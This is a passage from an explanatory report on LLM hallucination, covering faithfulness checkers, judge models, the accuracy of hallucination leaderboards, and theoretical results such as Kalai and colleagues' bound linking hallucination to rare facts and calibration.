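The second row is the false Berg summary, so FactCC was trained on this type of error. But random swaps are often much cruder. In one of the researchers' examples, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the article. A model trained on such cases may learn to spot odd sentences instead of comparing texts. The rules can also produce wrong labels. If the original sentence is "Anna Berg has won the Holm Prize", swapping in Anne gives another faithful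 sentence, but the program labels it unfaithful.

Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which are hard to create by rule. FactCC also judges one summary sentence at a time, so it can miss a "she" that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence.

When a version of FactCC highlighted the relevant words for human annotators, they needed 178 seconds per example instead of 225, and their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Some of the extra agreement may come from annotators following the same highlights, whether or not the highlights were right.

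AlignScore, from 2023, gets its training data from existing collections. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains, these come from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact checking and paraphrase. Every example becomes a pair of texts with a label for how well the second agrees with the first. To check a summary, AlignScore follows SummaC's steps but cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens:

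score = average over summary sentences of (highest score from any chunk)

Both Berg sentences fit into one chunk, which gives the model enough context to detect that there are two winners and work out what "won it" means. In a long report, the two facts might be in different chunks, and the model would again lack that context. The final average can still be high when one sentence is false and many others are faithful.

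More recent checkers train on errors closer to those that language models make. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. MiniCheck was trained on unfaithful examples written by GPT-4, which can be subtler than a random swap. HHEM, from the company Vectara, was trained partly on the annotated model output in RAGTruth. Vectara keeps the other details of its training confidential. Both checkers are small enough to process large numbers of texts with little computation. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, and by 2025 users had downloaded it more than 3.5 million times.

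Another type of checker reads a language model's activations while the model processes the source and the answer. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built one called RAGLens. Like HalluSAE, it uses a sparse autoencoder to obtain features, and it records the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the answer. It keeps the features that best predict human labels and adds up their contributions:

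g(p) = β₀ + Σ f_j(z_j)

Here p is the predicted probability of a hallucination, z_j is the highest value of feature j, f_j is a learned curve that converts this value to a contribution, and β₀ is a constant. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. Because the contributions are added, the software can trace a warning to single tokens, ideally "Anne" or "2019" in the Berg example. The method needs a model's activations, so it works with open models but not with one that returns only text. But an open model can read and check text that another model wrote.

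### Judge models

The simplest method to set up is to give a capable language model an instruction, followed by the source and the summary. The instruction might read: "Check whether the source supports every statement in the summary. Work through the statements one by one, then answer 'faithful' or 'unfaithful'." For the false Berg sentence, a good judge would note that the source gives 2019 as Anna's year and 2021 as Anne's, and answer "unfaithful". This method doesn't need a reference summary or special training, and it can handle paraphrases, pronouns and facts spread over several sentences.

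Tamber and colleagues compared three published prompts. Two give the judge the whole summary, and one of these also tells it to reason before answering. The third, from a toolkit called RAGAS, gives the judge a list of claims that another model has extracted from the summary. With a list, the judge is less likely to overlook one wrong year in a long text. But, as with FActScore, the false sentence can pass if the extraction separates Anne's name from the year.

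In these tests, the strongest judges, GPT-4o and o3-mini, did better when they checked whole summaries, while most of the small trained checkers did better when they checked one claim at a time. This fits the idea that splitting a summary into claims mainly helps models that can't keep track of a whole text, although the prompts for the large models also differed in other ways. Both judges are now old, and a 2026 model may need splitting even less.

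Xiong and colleagues list several drawbacks of judge models. Large ones are expensive to run on every answer, and a judge's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt. Judge models also have difficulty detecting hallucinations they produced themselves. A judge's explanation of its verdict can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached it, so a judge that makes a sensible remark about Anna and Anne may still get the next verdict wrong.

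FACTS Grounding, a public ranking of models, combined the verdicts of judges from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so that no model's preference for its own writing would decide the result. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of such a preference among three other judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, while the other two judges ranked it first. The judges differed much more in strictness, counting 31, 52 and 71 hallucinated responses in the same set of Gemini's responses. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judge.

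A prompt can also include examples that people have labelled. FaithJudge, a method proposed by Tamber and colleagues, gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with the unfaithful words marked and the relevant part of the source identified. For the Berg source, one example might be "Anna Berg, a physicist in Bergen, won the Holm Prize in 2019", with "a physicist in Bergen" marked as wrong. That label would indicate that the source contains two Bergs before the judge checks the new summary. Because the examples must come from the same article, the method suits a ranking that gives every model the same documents, but it can't check a summary of a contract that nobody has annotated.

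## How accurate are the checkers, and how often do current models fail them?

Researchers test a checker by running it on texts that people have labelled and counting how often its results match the labels. The labels are imperfect, since the *Averaging Bias* study found errors that annotators had missed or forgiven, but there is no better standard. The choice of score also matters because most summaries by a good model are faithful, so a checker can look accurate without finding any errors.

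### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose annotators have labelled 100 summaries of the Berg source and found that 90 are faithful and 10 give the wrong year for Anna's prize. One checker approves all 100. A second checker finds 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 18 faithful summaries.

| | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
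| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Looks for errors | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 80% | 80% |

The useless checker has the higher plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unfaithful and faithful summaries, is only 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Even when a checker has high balanced accuracy, most of its warnings can be wrong. Of the 26 summaries the second checker flags, 18 are faithful.

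### Checkers tested on older summaries

A checker's score also depends on which model wrote the summaries. AggreFact, a 2023 collection, pooled earlier datasets and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The ranking of checkers changed from group to group. Those systems are now obsolete, and a successor, LLM-AggreFact, added text from newer language models.

Tamber and colleagues found a similar shift when they ran the same checkers on several collections. The AggreFact summaries in their test came from T5, BART and PEGASUS, which predate ChatGPT. The RAGTruth summaries came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. These are the balanced accuracies when each checker judged whole summaries, with the same prompt for all three judge models:

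| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9% | 53.4% |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B as judge | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% |

On the older summaries, the first version of Vectara's HHEM scored slightly higher than Qwen, a model about 400 times its size. On the newer ones, HHEM scored 28 points lower than Qwen and barely better than chance. Newer models may make subtler errors, but the two collections also use different articles and annotators, so the age of the summaries may not fully explain the change.

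### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the summaries that are hardest for checkers to judge. The researchers took summaries from Vectara's public leaderboard, written by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B. They ran five checkers on each summary and kept articles for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed unsuitable articles, such as ones with stray advertisements, 75 articles and 750 summaries remained. The October 2024 preprint had a slightly smaller collection.

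Like the Berg source, some passages on the leaderboard combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession, to try to make models confuse them.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, highlighted every doubtful stretch of text and gave it one of three grades:

- Unwanted: the statement contradicts the source, or is neither supported by it nor true. "Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019" would be unwanted.
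- Benign: the statement isn't in the source, but it is true or sensible enough for a reader to accept. Writing "Oslo, Norway" instead of "Oslo" would be benign.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree. A summary might say that the two Bergs work together, although the source only calls them colleagues.

Each summary received the worst grade given to any part of it. Even these annotators often disagreed at first, and in some cases their agreement was no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.749 for telling unwanted hallucinations from faithful summaries. It fell to 0.582 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign additions counted as faithful.

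The checkers did badly. For this test, the researchers counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with RAGAS, which checks separate claims | 62.3% |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.2% |
| o3-mini as judge | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.2% |
| MiniCheck, three versions | 50.1% to 55.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% |

The detectors mostly made mistakes by missing hallucinations rather than raising false alarms. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of wrong verdicts came from accepting an unwanted hallucination as faithful.

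The selection method explains part of these low scores. When two checkers disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so a test made mostly of disagreements pushes both their scores towards 50%. HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o were both used to select the articles, so their scores would be higher on ordinary summaries. The results for MiniCheck and o1-mini are better evidence of a real weakness, because neither was used in the selection.

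Among the models that wrote the summaries, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, at 40%, but all the models summarized articles chosen for being difficult to check.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

FaithJudge, the method from Tamber and colleagues, uses the FaithBench labels to help a judge model. When it checks one summary, the judge also sees the nine other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels. The researchers left out summaries graded benign or questionable and compared the results with three prompts that contain no labelled examples. The middle column gives each judge's best result with any of those prompts:

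| Judge | Balanced accuracy without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

With the examples, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of 203 faithful summaries (87%). More examples mainly helped it find more errors. Majority votes among several judges reached only about 80%, so the researchers kept o3-mini as the sole judge.

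The gain is large, but it may not come from better checking against the article. If one model has confused the two Bergs and an annotator has marked the mistake, the judge only has to recognise the same mistake in another summary. The examples also helped with tasks other than summarising. On RAGTruth, balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

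FaithJudge also came closer than Vectara's existing leaderboard to the human ranking of the ten models. When all three grades counted as hallucinations, FaithJudge ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the annotators, while the leaderboard ordered 16 differently. However, the copy of Vectara's ranking in *FaithBench* differs on only 5 pairs by the same count, so FaithJudge's advantage depends on which version of the leaderboard is used.

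### Vectara's leaderboard, old and new

Vectara, which runs one of the best-known hallucination rankings, has a commercial interest in the problem it measures because it also sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the current leaderboard ends with an offer of both products. Vectara's own detector produces the leaderboard's rates.

The original board opened in 2023. A much harder one replaced it in November 2025:

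| | Old board | New board |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | About 1,000, with a median length of 217 words | More than 7,700, up to 32,000 tokens long |
| Instruction | Summarise the core information, using only the passage | Use only the passage, draw no inferences and stay within 20% of its length |
| Detector | In its last version, the open HHEM | The commercial HHEM |
| Refusals | Replies of five words or fewer | A set sentence for texts that the model can't summarise |

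Tom's Hardware's *AI Models Ranked By Hallucinations* reproduces the old instruction, which called for a "concise summary" but set no length limit. The new limit is strict for short texts. The Berg source has 24 words, so its summary could have only four, such as "Both Bergs won prizes." That leaves no room for the years, so a model can't get them wrong. A 20,000-word report allows a 4,000-word summary, which gives a model many more chances to make an error.

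The detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards this rate, but Vectara publishes a separate answer rate so that readers can see whether a model has avoided the difficult articles.

Vectara replaced the old board because the leading models' scores had become very close. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of the old board from 12 August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting had 0.8%. The board used about 1,000 articles, so that difference is roughly one summary.

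Hallucination rates were much higher when the new leaderboard opened. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The articles, the instruction and the detector had all changed, so the increase doesn't mean that models had become worse. About half of the new articles are complex, such as a page from a chip manual. Rates were higher for these and for longer articles.

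The most capable models did worse than a small one, possibly because they infer and explain more, which the instruction forbids. The published rates don't show whether this is the reason.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind (2024), tests question answering and rewriting as well as summarization. Each of its 1,719 examples has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. An answer passes if the document supports every claim that needs support, and the score is the share of answers that pass. Higher scores are better, unlike on Vectara's board.

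A model could score well by saying almost nothing, so the judges also fail answers that don't address the request. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges", which is faithful to the source but too vague to be useful.

When the benchmark launched in December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the prompt and replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so old and new scores aren't comparable. The score is now the average of the two judges' results.

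The researchers tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had labelled. They published percentages, from which one can work out the counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the old prompt | 10 of 68 | 249 of 252 | 81% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the new prompt | 33 of 68 | 210 of 252 | 76% | 66% |
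| GPT-5, with the new prompt | 46 of 68 | 183 of 252 | 72% | 70% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original judges, had the highest plain accuracy of any candidate but missed 58 of the 68 unfaithful answers. A program that approved every answer would have been 79% accurate, beating both of the new judges. Cheng and colleagues avoided favoring judges that approve too many answers by selecting them with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

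The new judges catch more errors but also reject many answers that people accepted. On these 320 answers, their average pass rate would be 70%, although people labelled 79% as faithful. At the same false-alarm rates, a model that never made an error would score only about 78%. Some apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators missed, but a score of 70% still doesn't show that 30% of answers are unfaithful.

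These were some of the scores in December 2025:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The margin of error is about two points for most models, so the order of the second, third and fourth is uncertain. Google runs the ranking, and the top four models all come from the two companies that supply the judges. The judges may be biased towards familiar writing, but o3 did very badly even though it comes from OpenAI, one of those two companies.

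News reports may instead quote the "FACTS Score", which averages a model's grounding score with its scores on three other tests, covering images, facts from memory and web search. Gemini 3 Pro led the combined ranking with 68.8% but came fourth on grounding.

As of 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with a score of 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Developers have since released newer models, and this score and the 2025 rates may not apply to them.

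### Why the rankings disagree

Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25 on Vectara's new leaderboard in November 2025 but came fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding a month later. The gap is even wider for o3-mini at its high setting, which had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard but 12.5% in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), about twice the 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Results on FaithJudge and Vectara's old leaderboard differ partly because the two use different documents. FaithJudge uses the difficult FaithBench articles, along with RAGTruth sources on which at least one model had hallucinated. Vectara's old leaderboard included many short, easy texts. A model that summarizes a 200-word news story faithfully may still hallucinate when summarizing a long report.

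A model that writes longer responses will have errors in a larger share of them, even if it is equally reliable on each claim, because each additional claim is another chance for an error.

Rankings also differ in whether they count true additions as hallucinations. On FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place with a rate of 48% when only unwanted hallucinations counted. When benign and questionable ones also counted, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. In 21% of its summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition.

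How refusals are counted can change a hallucination rate just as much. Suppose a model declines to summarise ten of 100 articles and hallucinates in two of the other 90. Vectara's board excludes refusals, so the model's rate there would be 2.2%. FaithJudge's ranking counts invalid responses as hallucinations, which could raise the rate to 12%. Vectara limits the problem in its chart of the top 25 by including only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

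Finally, the checkers' own errors affect the results. The rate that a ranking reports is:

reported rate = h × c + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the true share of unfaithful summaries, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. Suppose c is 80%. If one model has a true rate of 2% and an f of 10%, its reported rate will be 11.4%. If a second model has a true rate of 5% but its plainer style lowers f to 5%, its reported rate will be only 8.8%, so it will rank above the first model despite being less reliable.

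When errors are rare, false alarms can make up most of the reported rate. If a checker flags seven of 1,000 summaries, for a reported rate of 0.7%, all seven flags could be false. The checker may also have missed errors in the summaries it passed.

### What a rate of 3% or 10% means for a user

A 3% rate on Vectara's board means that the detector flagged about three of every 100 summaries, not 3% of sentences. One bad sentence can be enough to fail an otherwise correct summary. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A wrong dose in a medical summary counts the same as a wrong middle initial, and a flagged statement may even be true.

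The rate is an average for one collection of documents and one instruction. A model will probably make fewer errors when summarising short emails than when summarising technical manuals. The rate also doesn't measure errors on questions that a model answers from memory, where guessing is a separate problem.

Even a low rate of unfaithful summaries matters to someone who uses summaries often. If the true rate is 3% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one unfaithful summary among 20 is 46%. At 10%, the chance is 88%, and about two of the 20 would be unfaithful on average.

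Running a checker over summaries helps, but its false alarms take time to review. Suppose 30 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful and a checker performs as well as FaithJudge did with o3-mini. It would catch about 24 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 129 faithful summaries, so only about one warning in six would be correct. If 100 of the 1,000 were unfaithful, it would catch about 81 and raise about 120 false alarms, so about two warnings in five would be correct. As models improve, a larger share of warnings will be false unless checkers improve too. The names, dates and numbers in a summary of a contract or prescription are still worth comparing with the source, even if the checker has passed the summary.

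## Why would a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Suppose every sentence in a model's training text is true. Thousands of them have the form "… won the Holm Prize in …", so the model learns that a year comes at the end. If none of them mentions Anne Berg, the model will probably still end a sentence about her prize with a year, even though it has no information about which year is correct.

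Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, came out as a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Both versions also argue that tests that reward guessing contribute to hallucination, but the theorem concerns only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

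### Using a model as a classifier

A model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts statements above some threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on a set where half the items are valid statements, sampled as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

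Theorem 1 links the classifier's mistakes to the errors that the model writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
- δ is the miscalibration, |p̂(T) − p(T)|. T is the set of statements that the classifier accepts, p̂(T) is the total probability that the model gives them, and p(T) is their share of the text that the training data come from.

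A model that often confuses valid statements with errors on the test must therefore also write errors, unless δ is large. The theorem assumes error-free training text and holds for any architecture.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof has a separate case for each. The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each mistake of this kind adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

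The classifier can also reject a valid statement. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 40% of the training text, and therefore 20% of the test. If δ is zero, the model gives 40% of its probability to the statements the classifier rejects. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 40% must therefore go to errors, and 40% is twice the share of the test that the classifier wrongly rejects.

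Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose a model gives the accepted statements a total probability of 70%, although they make up only 60% of the text. Scaling their probabilities down and the others up would improve its predictions, so training tends to close the gap. For the usual training objective, δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this scaling, so a model with a nonzero δ has not reached a minimum of the loss.

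"Calibration" here means how closely the model's probabilities match the training text, rather than the usual sense of how closely its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A chatbot that is right 30% of the time when it reports 30% confidence can still have a large δ.

### Birthdays

If we ignore 29 February, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A version of the theorem that applies to questions uses these counts in place of |E| and |V|.

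Suppose a model knows the birthdays of half the people it is asked about. For the others it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It handles every wrong date correctly but misses half of the right ones, which make up a quarter of the test. With a miscalibration of 0.01, the theorem gives:

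err ≥ 2 × 0.25 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.48

The model will therefore give a wrong date at least about 48% of the time. Direct calculation gives about 50%, because the model guesses for half of the people and nearly every guess is wrong.

Some models never write an error, and the theorem must be consistent with them. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check several in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture by Kalai. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a miscalibration, δ, close to 1, because it gives all its probability to a sentence that is rare in the text. A perfect model has no miscalibration, but it also makes almost no mistakes in the test.

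A model that only repeats sentences from its training data also makes no errors. If those sentences cover half of the true text that people might write, its err_iiv is 0.25 and its δ is 0.5, so the bound is zero or negative. This model avoids errors by giving no probability to anything new, so it predicts text poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem doesn't show how often a model will lack the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues estimate this using Alan Turing's method for calculating the approximate probability of events that have not yet occurred. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Turing's method gives about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species.

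The same reasoning works for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer doesn't help with another. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound is uninformative for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

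The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, considers questions that the training data never answer. The model can't depend on the right answers to these questions, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever the classifier accepts or rejects, it will then be wrong on half of the test for each such question, on average. Theorem 1 doubles the classifier's error rate, so the model's error rate is at least roughly the probability of meeting an unanswered question. The singleton rate estimates that probability.

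The number of facts seen once indicates how many facts the model never saw, but the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. If 100 mentions of birthdays include 20 people mentioned once and ten celebrities mentioned eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once.

The correction for sample size also lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate. With a million training examples, the correction is 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million examples, the minimum is 18%.

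A calibrated model needn't do much worse than this. The supplement describes one that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest, and its error rate is at most about the singleton rate. It also abstains exactly as often as the training text does, which helps explain why adding "I don't know" to the text doesn't cure hallucination. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so a model that copies how often they admit ignorance abstains at a rate that reflects their knowledge rather than what it has learned.

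*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that hallucination rates can be estimated from simple counts of the training data if the model is calibrated well enough.

### Experiments with rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

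The direction of the result fits the theory, but a calibrated model should have reached a hallucination rate of nearly 100%. The lower bound on that rate subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the share of rare facts. If the bound holds, miscalibration must have been around 0.5 or more where that share was highest, so the experiment provides little evidence about well-calibrated models in that range.

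Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some randomly chosen training examples more than once. Repeating about 6% of the examples halved the bigram models' hallucinations in some cases. They also fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies. In the smallest, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Its accuracy at completing prompts stayed level, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slightly.

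The 40% doesn't carry over to other designs. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased hallucinations, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Repetition may also make a model state the repeated facts too often.

Miscalibration can also increase hallucinations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reused the bigram experiment with a training method that protects privacy by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example. This method made the model miscalibrated, which increased its hallucinations. Under Theorem 1, a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily do so.

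Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the assumptions of an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala to prove a stronger result. Any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If there are at most a thousandth as many facts as unseen statements, then with 95% probability, at least 98% of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods.

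But their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out inference. A model trained on the sentence "Anna Berg works in Oslo" can correctly state that she works in Norway, even if that statement never appears in its training text.

### Errors about well-documented facts

Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as home pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few references should be singletons. Yet models have often invented references. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but the bound doesn't explain it.

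Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself can cause errors. A neural network stores facts such as titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Because both sentences end in "out of", the model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

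DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, though the word has only one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Limited memory could explain some of the invented references. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) studied how a model with too little capacity should store random facts. They found that even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient solution gives high confidence to some falsehoods rather than abstaining or forgetting. Bloom filters, which are compact records of a list, make a similar trade-off. They recognise every item on the list but sometimes accept one that isn't there. A compressed memory of real titles might accept a plausible invented title in the same way.

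*The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates this problem from facts missing in the training data and calls compression "not a complete theory of hallucination". *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) likewise treats the explanations based on rare facts, classification and compression as complementary.

Errors in summaries also need an explanation other than rare facts, because the source supplies the information. Theorem 1 still covers these errors in principle, because a model that can't tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one will write some of both. But the singleton rate can't predict how many summaries will be unfaithful.

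### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't have to hallucinate. Their example is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text. Later training can move a model away from that distribution, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

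Some claims that hallucination is inevitable come from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all. Results that Church and Turing published in the 1930s imply that if a program must answer yes or no to every question in a rich enough formal domain, such as whether any given computer program will ever stop, some of its answers will be wrong.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows that a program allowed to abstain can avoid errors, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. In formal arithmetic, for instance, no program that always replies can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. Imamura notes that the result is not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to questions about birthdays or prizes, because a finite list can hold all the answers.

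Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute hallucination to the transformer architecture. They argue that a transformer represents only associations between tokens, has to produce some continuation, and can't detect when it lacks information. In their view, changing how tests score abstention would therefore not remove the cause. As evidence, they cite their experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. It let no false answers through on questions about US rivers and philosophers.

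The experiment doesn't support Ackermann and Emanuilov's diagnosis. A checker with access to the right answers would block false ones whether the cause was architecture, missing facts or bad incentives. A model can also write "I don't know", which weakens the argument that models state falsehoods because they must always produce text. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that such refusals are only learned patterns, but they can still be useful if they appear on the right questions.

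Their rebuttal also focuses on the argument about incentives and mostly doesn't address Theorem 1. The two sides are fairly close on pretraining, since both expect a model that only continues text to invent details where it has little training data. The theorem, though, doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

### False statements in the training text

Real training text contains mistakes, myths and lies, and models can repeat them. Kalai and colleagues leave these out of their analysis to show that models would hallucinate even without them. They expect error rates to be higher when the training text includes falsehoods. Later training reduces some of the repeated errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

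Questions unlike anything in the training data can cause errors too. A model that has often seen the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may answer a changed version as if it were the original. Other questions are too hard to compute, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key, and "I don't know" would be a valid answer to those as well.

### Learning new facts can damage old ones

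True statements can also cause errors if a model learns them during fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), later controlled studies found that unfamiliar facts also increased hallucinations in long texts.

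Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had already known. In the smallest model, accuracy first rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the training contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

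To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries 10,000 invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, and two groups fell in between. The similarity column compares the model's activations for the invented names with those for real cities before the training:

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
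|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

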